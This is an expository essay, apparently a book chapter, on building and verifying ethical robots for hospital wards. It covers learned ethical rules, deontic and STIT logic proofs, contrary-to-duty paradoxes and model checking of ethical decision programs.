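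*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas. The program starts without a list of duties and builds one with an ethicist's help. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, use a finer scale or name a feature that distinguishes the cases. For example, if ethicists want the ward robot to remind one patient but not another whose case has the same scores, they have to give a reason, which might be that the second patient is asleep.

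The Andersons defend learned rules partly by arguing that ethicists agree about many particular cases, even where they disagree about theory. They also expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. People can inspect the learned rule and trace any decision to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. The method follows John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium. As Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains, this means generalising from intuitions about cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating until the principle agrees with intuition.

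To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. But 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers matched every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. A majority gave the same answer as the program on every question, though the ethicists differed from it most on refusals of treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. That might work, but the ethicists would then be judging descriptions in which someone had already picked out what matters, which may be the hard part of a decision on a hospital ward.

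### The objection to intuitions

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim think ethicists' intuitions are poor material for training a machine. They point out that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. If we build machines partly to avoid human error, it is odd to train them on human intuitions.

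In one example, a patient refuses a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable. The Andersons conclude that the robot should not notify the overseer, because doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim find no basis for this conclusion apart from expert opinion. On their account, one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with what the other plans to do. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but this is not a plan, so notifying the overseer would not in itself violate his autonomy. It would be different if the hospital responded by withdrawing a privilege he planned to use, unless he had given informed consent to that arrangement beforehand.

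If they are right, autonomy should score 0 for both actions. The only difference is then in benefit, which is +2 in favour of notifying and −2 in favour of not notifying. Both values satisfy MedEthEx's clause "harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1", so by the learned rule each action is preferable to the other. The original team had excluded a score of 0 for autonomy because their dilemma always involved autonomy, and the rule is consistent on all 18 of their cases. Outside those cases, a theorem prover could validly derive two contradictory verdicts from the rule.

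Hooker and Kim would derive rules from the logic of reasons for acting. Someone who lies for convenience must be able to suppose that everyone with the same reason lies too, but then nobody would believe the lie and lying would no longer be convenient. They add their principle about autonomy and a requirement that the agent choose, from the actions that pass both tests, one it can rationally believe maximises utility.

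Some of their criticism is weaker than it looks. They cite research to show that ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's, but concede in a footnote that the research compared ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and did not study their intuitions directly. They also rely on an intuition of their own when they object to numerical scores for autonomy. Their objection is that a small benefit to each of ten thousand people could outweigh sending an innocent manager to prison, which is a problem only for someone who already thinks that imprisoning her would be wrong.

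The Andersons would not let a machine decide where ethicists disagree, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) they recommended keeping humans in the loop in such cases. Hooker and Kim make a better point here when they answer that not choosing is itself a choice. The ward robot can usually call a nurse, but a patient in pain goes on suffering until one comes, so someone still has to decide what the robot should do in the meantime.

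### Particularism

Moral particularists doubt that any finite set of principles can capture good moral judgement. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another. For example, a patient's refusal to take his tablets is normally a reason for a robot to leave him alone. But if he told a nurse that afternoon that he gets confused at night, will probably refuse his tablets, and wants the robot to keep asking, his refusal is a much weaker reason to stop. It may even be a sign that he needs the help he asked for.

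The Andersons' rules exclude this possibility for the duties themselves. Every clause sets only minimums, so a higher score on a duty can never make an action worse. The Andersons can reply that circumstances change the scores, not the duties. Because of the patient's request this afternoon, accepting his refusal tonight shows less respect for his autonomy and should score lower. Anderson and Anderson allow for something like this when they leave other parts of the system to work out each feature's current value. The reply saves the rule, but it moves the difficult judgement into the scoring, which the rule does not govern.

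Marcello Guarini trained an artificial neural network to classify cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it explicit principles. The network gave plausible answers to new cases, but Guarini concluded that principles are still needed because people seem to use them when they revise earlier judgements.

A ward robot does not need a complete theory of morality, since it has few actions to choose from and can call a nurse when a case is unusual. But it has to recognise when to call. If its program has no feature for what the patient said this afternoon, the robot will treat his "no" as an ordinary refusal.

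### Chosen codes and hybrid systems

People who write a code by hand also rely on judgements about cases. The Andersons rejected utilitarianism because it permits killing one person to save five. In Bringsjord and colleagues' intensive-care example, as Dyoub and colleagues recount it, the candidate codes range from a harsh utilitarian one, which leads to ending one patient's life support and delaying the other's pain relief, to a benevolent one, which leads to neither. Anyone who prefers the benevolent code because of these results is judging the codes by a case.

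A committee that writes "never release a drug without a doctor's order" also generalises from cases its members remember or imagine, but it seldom records them. MedEthEx's four cases are recorded, so a critic can dispute each one. However, the committee can explain what its rule is for, which helps when a case arises that nobody thought of.

Dyoub and colleagues recommend a hybrid that uses logic programming for both hand-written and learned rules. In *answer set programming*, a rule can apply unless there is evidence of an exception. For example, a robot should bring a painkiller if a doctor has ordered it and nothing indicates that the patient has refused it. Inductive logic programming can supply details that are hard to write in advance. It needs far fewer examples than statistical machine learning, which matters because ethical cases with agreed answers are scarce. A hospital could write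 the ban on unordered drugs by hand and use judged cases to teach a program when another reminder becomes badgering. If a new case changes the learned rule, an engineer has to redo any proof that relied on the old one.

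## Proving that a robot's action is permissible

A robot with an ethical code, whether a committee wrote it or a program learned part of it from cases, still needs a way to apply the code before it acts. Bringsjord and colleagues described a general procedure for this and worked through it for their two intensive care robots.

### From a code to a query

The overseers begin by choosing the code. The proposal favors no ethical theory and allows people to blend them, so a hospital might regulate painkiller doses on utilitarian grounds and mercy killing by strict duties. The hospital's code would also classify each relevant medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context.

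Logicians then translate the code into formulas of a logic with an exact grammar and fixed rules of inference. Engineers add general axioms with no ethical content, for example that if lunch is later than breakfast and breakfast is later than the night round, then lunch is later than the night round. They also add facts about the robot's workplace, such as the floor plan. Programmers implement the rules of inference so that a theorem prover can search for proofs from all these formulas. Before each meaningful action, the robot's software has the prover search for a proof that the action is permissible. If the prover reaches no verdict, the robot pauses and people decide. They use an interactive reasoning system that lets them combine their own reasoning with queries to theorem provers and to programs that look for counter-models.

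The paper calls for these proofs to be in natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition, derives something from it and then discharges it, as mathematicians do. Many theorem provers instead use resolution, whose proofs the paper describes as "generally impenetrable to human beings". The proofs need to be readable because a human overseer may have to check one at short notice, even in the middle of the night.

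The procedure is meant to ensure that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. The second condition is needed because a ward robot that never left its charging bay might do nothing impermissible. A query before each action serves only the first condition, because it checks only the actions the robot proposes and would miss an obligatory dose that the robot never proposed bringing. The software must therefore also search regularly for actions the robot is obliged to take.

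A code that only lists forbidden actions causes a different problem. If opening a window is not on the list, the prover cannot prove that it is forbidden or that it is permissible, and the robot has to stop and ask. The designers could add a rule that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible. The robot would then interrupt people less, but it could do any harmful thing that the committee forgot to forbid. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a real code to put every basic action open to the robot into one of the three categories, which would avoid the problem but make the code much longer.

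Suspending action can also cause harm. A robot that pauses while deciding whether to switch off life support leaves it running, but one that pauses halfway through an operation may kill the patient. The code therefore has to cover what the robot does while it waits.

### Standard deontic logic

The simplest logic for the purpose is *standard deontic logic*. It adds one operator to ordinary logic, ○, and ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. Logicians define the other two categories from it: P is forbidden if ○¬P, and permissible if ¬○¬P. The logic has three axiom schemas:

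- **A1.** Every tautology, such as P ∨ ¬P (where ∨ means "or").
- **A2.** ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q)
- **A3.** ○P → ¬○¬P

It also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens lets us infer Q from P and P → Q. The other rule lets us infer ○P from P, but only if P is a theorem, so we can't infer that a robot ought to have dropped a tray just because it did.

*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) explains the operator ○ using possible worlds. ○P is true if P is true in every ideal world, that is, every world where things are as they ought to be. Axiom A3 guarantees at least one such world, so it rules out any code that both requires and forbids the same thing. It also provides the simplest proofs of permissibility. If d is "the robot delivers the dose" and the code yields ○d, then A3 gives ¬○¬d, so delivering the dose is permissible.

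The axioms have some odd consequences, because whenever P → Q is a theorem, so is ○P → ○Q. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) illustrates this with Alf Ross's well-known puzzle, in which the duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it. On the ward, a robot that ought to deliver a painkiller also ought to deliver it or throw it away. This is harmless as long as the robot has to satisfy all its obligations, because throwing the drug away still violates the original one. It would be dangerous if a programmer let the robot pick any one obligation the prover derived and satisfy only that.

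### Agents and their choices

Standard deontic logic has no symbol for who should act. ○d is true or false of the ward as a whole, so two robots that both have this formula may each leave the job to the other. The philosopher John Horty developed an operator for what a particular agent ought to do. *Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) argues that this operator is better than equating what an agent ought to do with what ought to be the case about the agent. Bringsjord and colleagues used a later version of Horty's logic, with axioms from Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004). This version has two operators for each agent. For robot R1, Δ₁P means "R1 sees to it that P" and ⊙₁P means "R1 ought to see to it that P".

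The intensive-care example shows how they work. R1 looks after the patient on life support and can end it, and R2 looks after the patient in pain and can delay her drug. Together their choices lead to one of four worlds, which the authors labelled from best (+!!) to worst (−!!):

| | R2 delivers the drug | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

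R1 chooses the row and R2 chooses the column. A robot sees to it that P if P is true in every world compatible with its choice. In the top-left world, R1 sees to it that life support continues, because it continues everywhere in the top row. R1 does not see to it that the other patient gets her drug, because R2 could have delayed it. The logic assumes that agents are independent, meaning that neither robot can prevent the other from making a choice, so every row meets every column.

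To define obligations, Horty gave each world a number for its value and compared choices by *dominance*. Roughly, one choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and an agent ought to see to whatever its best choices guarantee. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted an example that was neutral about utilitarianism, so the labels in their table are bare symbols, and the robots' duties come only from the codes. If the labels stood for values like Horty's, they would determine the robots' duties without any code. The top row would be better than the bottom row in both columns, so R1 ought to keep life support on, and R2 ought to deliver the drug for the same kind of reason.

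Horty's logic also implies a form of "ought implies can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) distinguishes ten readings of that principle. On the reading that holds in Horty's logic, if an agent ought to see to it that P, then it has an available choice that guarantees P. If the ward robot's drug drawer jams, a code that states unconditionally that the robot ought to deliver the dose contradicts the facts about the drawer. The committee has to make the duty conditional on a working drawer and add a duty to call a nurse when it jams.

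Murakami concluded in 2004 that the logic is essentially the same as standard deontic logic and has the same paradoxes. A hospital that uses it gains a way to write down whose job something is.

### The intensive-care proof

The four candidate codes are J, J*, O and O*. Each letter stands for a sentence such as "code J is in force", and formulas connect these sentences to the robots' duties. Here *term* means that R1's patient loses life support, and *delay* means that R2's patient gets her drug late.

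| Code | Formulas | Duties if the code is in force |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙₁term | R1 ought to end life support |
| J* | J* → J, J* → ⊙₂delay | The same, and R2 ought to delay the drug |
| O | O → ⊙₂¬delay | R2 ought not to delay the drug |
| O* | O* → O, O* → ⊙₁¬term | The same, and R1 ought to keep life support on |

The English versions in the author manuscript do not quite match these formulas. For J*, the English says that R1 has the duty to delay the drug. For O*, it says that the first patient's life is sustained, but the formula means only that R1 *ought* to sustain it. The error about J* is trivial, but because of the error about O*, overseers who read only the English would mistake a requirement for a guarantee.

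Four more formulas connect the robots' choices to the labels in the first table. The one for the best outcome is (Δ₁¬term ∧ Δ₂¬delay) → (+!!), where ∧ means "and". The final assumption, called "natural and key" in the paper, is that the robots meet all *stringent* obligations. A robot's obligation to see to it that P is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P. The assumption is ⊙₁⊙₁P → Δ₁P for R1 and ⊙₂⊙₂P → Δ₂P for R2.

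The prover can now look for a proof of (+!!) from each code. For O* there is one:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O* | Supposition |
| 2 | O | Line 1 and O* → O |
| 3 | ⊙₂¬delay | Line 2 and O → ⊙₂¬delay |
| 4 | ⊙₁¬term | Line 1 and O* → ⊙₁¬term |
| 5 | ⊙₂⊙₂¬delay | Line 3, since obligations are themselves obligatory |
| 6 | ⊙₁⊙₁¬term | Line 4, for the same reason |
| 7 | Δ₂¬delay | Line 5 and the key assumption |
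| 8 | Δ₁¬term | Line 6 and the key assumption |
| 9 | (+!!) | Lines 7 and 8 and the formula for the best outcome |

From O alone, the prover can derive lines 3, 5 and 7, but nothing about R1. In one counter-model, O is in force, R2 obeys it and delivers the drug, but R1 ends life support and the outcome is −!. If a hospital adopted O because every rule in it was humane, it would leave R1, the more dangerous robot, unregulated.

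The answer for J and J* is also no. With J*, the prover can even derive the worst outcome, because the key assumption makes the robots obey their code whether it is kind or cruel. But "no" means only that there is no proof of (+!!). The formulas do not entail that (+!!) is false, because they do not state that the four outcomes exclude one another.

The paper then concludes from these answers that, since only O* yields the best outcome, the system sets the code to O*. Murakami summarized this as the system picking a code that produces a desirable outcome. This reverses the procedure, in which people select the code before the prover runs. The choice of code now depends on who labelled the outcomes. If an administrator concerned only with costs and organs had attached (+!!) to the bottom right cell, the same reasoning would have selected J*.

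### The assumption that the robots comply

Bringsjord and colleagues did not spell out how lines 5 and 6 go from an obligation to an obligation about that obligation. They left it to human overseers, working with an interactive system, to decide how stringent obligations should be. They also remarked that the formula has the same form as a known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.

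Later work on the logic justifies the step from ⊙₁P to ⊙₁⊙₁P. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives each agent a fixed set of ideal worlds at each moment. ⊙₁P is true at any world of a moment if and only if P is true in all of R1's ideal worlds at that moment. So if ⊙₁P is true in one world of the moment, it is true in all of them, including the ideal ones, and therefore ⊙₁⊙₁P is true as well.

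The converse also holds, because if ⊙₁⊙₁P is true, then ⊙₁P is true in at least one ideal world, and so in every world of the moment. Bringsjord and colleagues meant stringent obligations to be a more severe kind than ordinary ones, such as the duty to be on time for a meeting, but in this logic the two kinds are equivalent. The key assumption therefore amounts to ⊙₁P → Δ₁P and its counterpart for R2, which means that both robots do everything they ought to do.

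The key assumption, that agents do their duty, cannot be a theorem, because a logic that guaranteed it would be useless for reasoning about misconduct. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of Jade, who ought to cycle on the left in London, is able to, and cycles on the right. The intensive-care example has a similar counter-model, in which O* is in force, R2 delivers the drug, and R1 ends life support in breach of its duty. Every formula for the codes and outcomes is true in this model, but the best outcome does not occur, so without the key assumption the answer to the fourth query is no.

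The proof thus assumes, rather than shows, that a robot's program obeys the code. The hospital can still use the proof to test the code itself. Code O fails that test because even robots that obeyed it perfectly could let a patient die.

Furbach and colleagues reran the example in standard deontic logic, without agents or the key assumption, and also found that only O* works. Their theorem prover, Hyper, took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including translation into its input language. They tested whether O* allows an ideal world without the best outcome. It does not, which establishes ○(+!!), that the best outcome ought to occur. This is weaker than their claim that the best outcome "will come to pass" if O* is operative, because the actual world may not be ideal.

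The general procedure does not need the key assumption either, because it requires a proof about permissibility, not outcomes. Line 4 means that ending life support is forbidden. By the counterpart of A3 for ⊙₁, R1 therefore has no duty to end it, so keeping it on is permissible. As long as the formulas are consistent, no correct prover will return a proof that ending life support is permissible, so a robot that acts only when it has a proof that the action is permissible will not end it. Trust in the robot then depends on the program that connects the prover to the robot's arms.

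### When someone has already failed

Robots that satisfy these two conditions never create an unethical situation, but people will, and Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions don't cover what a robot should do then. For example, nurses miss doses and visitors bring in their own drugs. Many hospital rules apply only after something has gone wrong. Logicians call such rules *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which van der Torre and Tan (2003) define as obligations in force only if someone has violated another obligation.

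Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how hard they are to formalise. Bringsjord and colleagues give a medical version, in which s is "Jones performs life-saving surgery" and t is "Jones tells the patient he is going to do so":

1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
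4. ¬s. He doesn't perform it.

This situation is possible, and the authors thought it had probably happened in some hospital. But axiom A2 turns line 2 into ○s → ○t, and with line 1 this gives ○t. Lines 3 and 4 give ○¬t. By A3, ○t entails ¬○¬t, so the four sentences lead to a contradiction.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A robot with these four formulas in its memory could validly prove that any action is permissible, including ending a patient's life support, so one surgeon's lapse would disable the safeguard for every patient. Overseers therefore need a program that keeps checking the robot's formulas for consistency. Hyper proved a set of this kind inconsistent in 0.03 seconds, but detecting the contradiction does not settle what the robot should do about the surgeon.

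Furbach and colleagues compared three ways of writing such rules, using an example about theft and punishment. Their versions carry over to the ward. Suppose a nurse ought to give a dose at ten o'clock (g), and the robot keeps the record of doses given (r). She forgets. In every version ○g and ¬g are true, and only the two conditional rules differ:

| | If she gives it, record it | If she doesn't, don't record it | What follows |
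|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | ○(g → r) | ¬g → ○¬r | A contradiction |
| Version B | ○(g → r) | ○(¬g → ¬r) | ○r: the robot ought to record a dose nobody gave |
| Version C | g → ○r | ¬g → ○¬r | ○¬r: the robot ought not to record it |

Version B is consistent but dangerous, since the next nurse would see the record and think the patient had had the medicine. Its rule against false records, ○(¬g → ¬r), adds nothing because it already follows from ○g, as does ○(¬g → r).

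Furbach and colleagues prefer Version C, which gives the right instruction here. They point out that it too has a redundant rule, because g → ○r follows from ¬g. A stranger problem is that in an ideal world the nurse gives the dose and the robot fails to record it, because ○g and ○¬r are both true and together imply ○(g ∧ ¬r). In their own example, a thief ought to be punished, and they note that he is punished in the ideal world. But he also ought not to steal, so in that world he is punished without having stolen.

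The difficulty remains even when each duty is assigned to an agent. Take Version A in Horty's logic, with the nurse responsible for g and the robot for the record. The robot ought to see to it that g → r and, because the nurse has forgotten, that ¬r. Together these entail that the robot ought to see to it that ¬g. Since ought implies can, the robot can ensure that the nurse does not give the dose, while the nurse can ensure that she does. Agents are independent in this logic, so there must be a possible world in which both succeed, but that is impossible because the dose would be both given and not given.

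The problem arises partly because the logic puts both choices at the same moment, but by the time the robot updates the record, ten o'clock has passed and the nurse can no longer give the dose on time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists several families of solutions, including ones that add time, change the deontic operator or the "if", or bring in actions and agents. In a *dyadic* deontic logic, for instance, obligations come with a condition. ○(r | g) means that r is true in the best of the worlds where g is true, and ○(¬r | ¬g) means that r is false in the best of the worlds where g is false. Both can be true together with ○g and ¬g, because each concerns a different set of worlds. The robot then also needs a rule for choosing which condition to act on, and a sensible rule is to treat as fixed whatever nobody can now change.

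Such logics have to rank worlds that are less than ideal. Horty's numbers could represent second-best and third-best possibilities, but Murakami proved that every consistent formula of her version has a model with only two values, 0 and 1, so the formulas cannot distinguish a bad situation from a worse one. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) added time to the logic and warned that two values can then give undesirable results for contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, if the missed dose gives every remaining course of events a value of 0, none is better than another, and the robot has no reason to keep an honest record.

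Bringsjord and colleagues knew in 2006 that some deontic logics could handle Chisholm's case and were trying to adapt and mechanise them. Work on time continues, for example in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025). A hospital should test any proposed logic on violations before adopting it, because all three versions in the table look reasonable in English and Version B would pass every test in which the nurse remembered the dose.

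### Expressiveness and speed

The intensive-care example needs only a handful of sentences about two named robots. A rule such as Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being or through inaction allow one to come to harm, has to cover all robots, all humans and all kinds of harm. Bringsjord and colleagues suggested that it would need a formula of roughly this kind:

> ∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ¬p))

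Here ∀ means "for all". For every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen. The logic used in the example cannot express this, because it cannot generalise over states of affairs. It is also easy to make such a formula too strong. If ought implies can, as it does in Horty's logic, this one implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human. A ward robot cannot stop a patient in another building from falling, so the formula is false unless it is restricted to injuries that the robot can prevent.

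Reasoning takes longer in richer logics. Murakami proved that her version of Horty's logic is *decidable*, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. First-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable. A program can eventually find any proof that exists, but no program can recognise every case where there is none. Bringsjord listed the general question of whether a formula follows from given premises among the problems that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot solve. A robot waiting for an answer may therefore be unable to tell whether a proof is slow or impossible. It needs a time limit, after which it treats the question as unresolved and calls someone.

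The researchers wanted to encode their deontic logics in first-order logic because its theorem provers are very fast. To do this, they turned the operators into functions, so that "if O* is in force, R1 ought to keep life support on" becomes *O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term)))*, where *o* stands for "ought", *n* for "not", and *T* marks what is provable. They estimated that a robot's code, axioms and facts would come to no more than four million formulas, and cited work from 2004 as evidence that computers could already reason over that many quickly enough. But the number of formulas isn't the only difficulty, because even a very short question can have a very long proof.

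Decidability does not guarantee speed either. Lyon and van Berkel report that, in the logic of "seeing to it that" without obligations, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for a single agent, like many scheduling puzzles that computers often solve well in practice. With several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so the running time of any method must grow roughly exponentially on the hardest inputs. A hospital that proves one robot's actions permissible and then buys a second robot may have a much harder problem, though formulas as simple as those for R1 and R2 are far from the worst case.

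Lyon and van Berkel also found that the implementation Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello described in 2005 did not guarantee that the search for a proof would stop, did not construct explicit proofs automatically, and gave no explanation when a search failed. Their algorithm detects when it is repeating itself, always halts, and returns either a proof or a counter-model. It can check what duties an agent has in a given situation, whether a proposed choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil all of them together. A counter-model is especially useful to an overseer. For code O, it would show her a ward on which R1 ends life support without breaking any rule. Lyon and van Berkel concede that such methods may not be the best for decisions a robot has to make quickly.

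A hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by having people run the slow proofs beforehand. If they have already proved that delivering a dose is permissible whenever a doctor has ordered it, the patient has not refused it and the drawer works, the robot only has to check those three conditions at the bedside. Using a simpler logical language can also help. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) takes rules for autonomous systems that philosophers, lawyers and other experts write in ordinary language, and translates them into classical logic using a linguistic analysis of how people phrase them. Standard reasoning tools can then be used on the rules, but an engineer who needs to represent a duty about a duty, or what should follow a violation, has to build it in by other means.

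### Where no one can state the code

Proving that an action is permissible requires an ethical code, as Bringsjord and colleagues conceded. For life-or-death work, they wanted principles that ethicists and computer scientists can express in clear English. Their discussion suggests that the standard should be stricter, since Asimov's laws are in clear English and they still could not formalise them in the logic of their example. "Do not badger a patient who has refused a pill" is just as clear to a nurse, but a prover cannot use the rule until someone decides how many reminders amount to badgering and whether the count starts again when the patient wakes up.

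## Checking that the robot's program obeys the rules

Even if the hospital proves that the ward robot ought to bring a painkiller, the robot's program might not make it do so. The hospital therefore also needs to prove that the program chooses only actions the ethical code allows, whatever information it receives.

An engineer can derive such a theorem step by step, as in the earlier proof that the morphine total stays within its limit. The alternative is *model checking*, in which software tests the required property in every state that a model of the program can reach. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, researchers apply this method to ethical machines more often than any other. It runs automatically once someone has built the model and stated the property. If the property fails, the software returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps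 that leads to the failure.

### Seventeen states on a ward

Suppose the robot's decision program stores three beliefs, each true or false: a painkiller is due under a doctor's order, the patient has refused it, and a nurse is free. The robot can deliver the drug, call the nurse if one is free, or leave the patient alone. The hospital ranks three wrongs, from least to most serious:

1. taking a nurse away from other work
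2. leaving a patient whose painkiller is due with neither the drug nor a nurse
3. giving a drug that is not due or that the patient has refused

A plan's score is the number assigned to the worst wrong it involves, or 0 if it involves none. The property to check is that the robot never chooses a plan when one with a lower score is available.

The programmer writes three rules, and the robot follows the first one that applies:

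- If a painkiller is due, the patient has refused it and a nurse is free, call the nurse.
- If a painkiller is due, deliver it.
- Otherwise, leave the patient alone.

The model checker starts from a single state, in which the program has read nothing. Three true-or-false beliefs can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, which gives eight more states, and the program's choice turns each of these into one further state. That makes 17. When no painkiller is due, the program leaves the patient alone, which scores 0. The other four cases are these:

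| A painkiller is due and | Deliver | Call nurse | Leave alone | The program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not refused, nurse free | 0 | 1 | 2 | Deliver |
| not refused, no nurse free | 0 | – | 2 | Deliver |
| refused, nurse free | 3 | 1 | 2 | Call nurse |
| refused, no nurse free | 3 | – | 2 | Deliver |

The last row is the counterexample. When no nurse is free, the first rule does not apply, so the program moves on to the second and gives a patient a drug he has refused. An engineer who tested the robot only while nurses were free would never have seen this. Once an engineer adds "and the patient has not refused it" to the second rule, the checker goes through the 17 states again and returns "property holds".

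Each additional true-or-false belief doubles the number of combinations, so adding ten would raise it from eight to 8,192. A program that remembers earlier events has even more states. The checker stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already examined, so it can sometimes finish checking even a program that runs all night.

### An aircraft that ranks its wrongs

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking on software for an unmanned civilian aircraft. They wrote the software as a *BDI agent*, a program that stores beliefs (information about its surroundings), desires (long-term aims) and intentions (the aims it is currently pursuing), and selects plans by explicit rules.

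In normal flight the agent uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, which the researchers assumed to be ethical. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, it requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and a policy ranks those concerns for the current phase of the flight. The agent compares the most serious violations first and, if two plans tie, prefers the one with fewer violations. So it may do something unethical, but only if its other options are no better.

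The researchers worked out three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the brakes fail on the runway, and the aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The agent turns left. In another, fuel is low, and the agent lands on an empty public road rather than in a field with people or a field with power lines. In the third, an intruder approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming, so the agent breaks the rule and turns left. When that fails too, it returns to base. This risks a collision with an aircraft, but an emergency landing would carry the same risk and also violate two other concerns.

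Only the intruder scenario went through the model checker. The model let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail. The team checked four properties, one for each concern. The property for the gravest concern, φ₄ (do not collide with aircraft), was

> □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent has the belief that". In words, if the chosen plan risks a collision, so does every plan that the agent has not yet tried. The other three properties were similar, with longer lists of concerns. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

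These properties are weaker than the policy. If the left turn fails, the agent can only make an emergency landing or return to base, and the policy prefers returning to base. A faulty agent that made the emergency landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates φ₄, which is on all four lists. Dennis and colleagues noted that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

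Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified in a longer study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Slavkovik describe how the team replaced the planner with a component that labelled plans at random, and the checker went through every combination of labels. With three plans and four concerns, for example, each plan can have any of 16 sets of labels, which makes 16³ = 4,096 combinations. The result therefore doesn't depend on which emergencies the researchers thought of. But the agent gets its labels from outside, as Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), so if the planner labelled a dreadful plan harmless, the agent could choose it without violating the verified property.

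Others have model checked rules closer to deontic logic. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) built a prototype whose model classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

### A robot that simulates its options

Alan Winfield's group at the University of the West of England built robots that predict the consequences of their actions. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to verify one of these robots using a simplified model on a five-by-five grid, but the model's probabilities of a successful rescue differed greatly from those in experiments. One lesson was that accurate models are hard to extract from ordinary robot code. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote the ethical part of a new robot's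 program in a restricted style that software could automatically translate into a model.

The robot has an ethical layer between the part of its controller that proposes tasks and the part that moves its motors. About once a second, a simulation module predicts the outcome of each task. It assumes a human walks in a straight line towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. For each task, it calculates how close the human and the robot would come to danger and how close the robot would get to its goal. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could move into the human's path.

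A decision module then chooses a task by explicit logical rules. It compares tasks first on the human's safety, then on how well they carry out a human's order, and then on the robot's own safety. This is the order of Asimov's three laws, which the team used as a convenient ethical code for testing despite their well-known faults. Distances beyond a set threshold count as equally safe, so the robot does not disobey an order just to increase someone's distance from danger from three metres to four. An earlier version combined all the measures into one number, which made its decisions harder to explain and verify.

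The experiments used two Nao robots, one of which played a human, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with a "dangerous" object and a safe one. When the ethical robot's own goal was the dangerous object, it went to the safe one. When the "human" ordered it to go to the dangerous object, it obeyed. When the "human" walked towards danger, the robot intercepted him at some risk to itself, even when it had been ordered to go elsewhere. A fifth experiment added a rule favouring places where the robot would have time to wait, and the robot then met the "human" on his path instead of approaching from the side. The paper reports one demonstration of each experiment as representative of several trials.

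Model checking covered situations that nobody had staged. The checker fed the decision module every possible result of comparing the tasks, and tested three properties that correspond to Asimov's laws:

- No rejected task is safer for the human than the chosen one.
- If a rejected task would have carried out the order better, the chosen one is safer for the human.
- If a rejected task would have been safer for the robot, the chosen one carries out the order better or is safer for the human.

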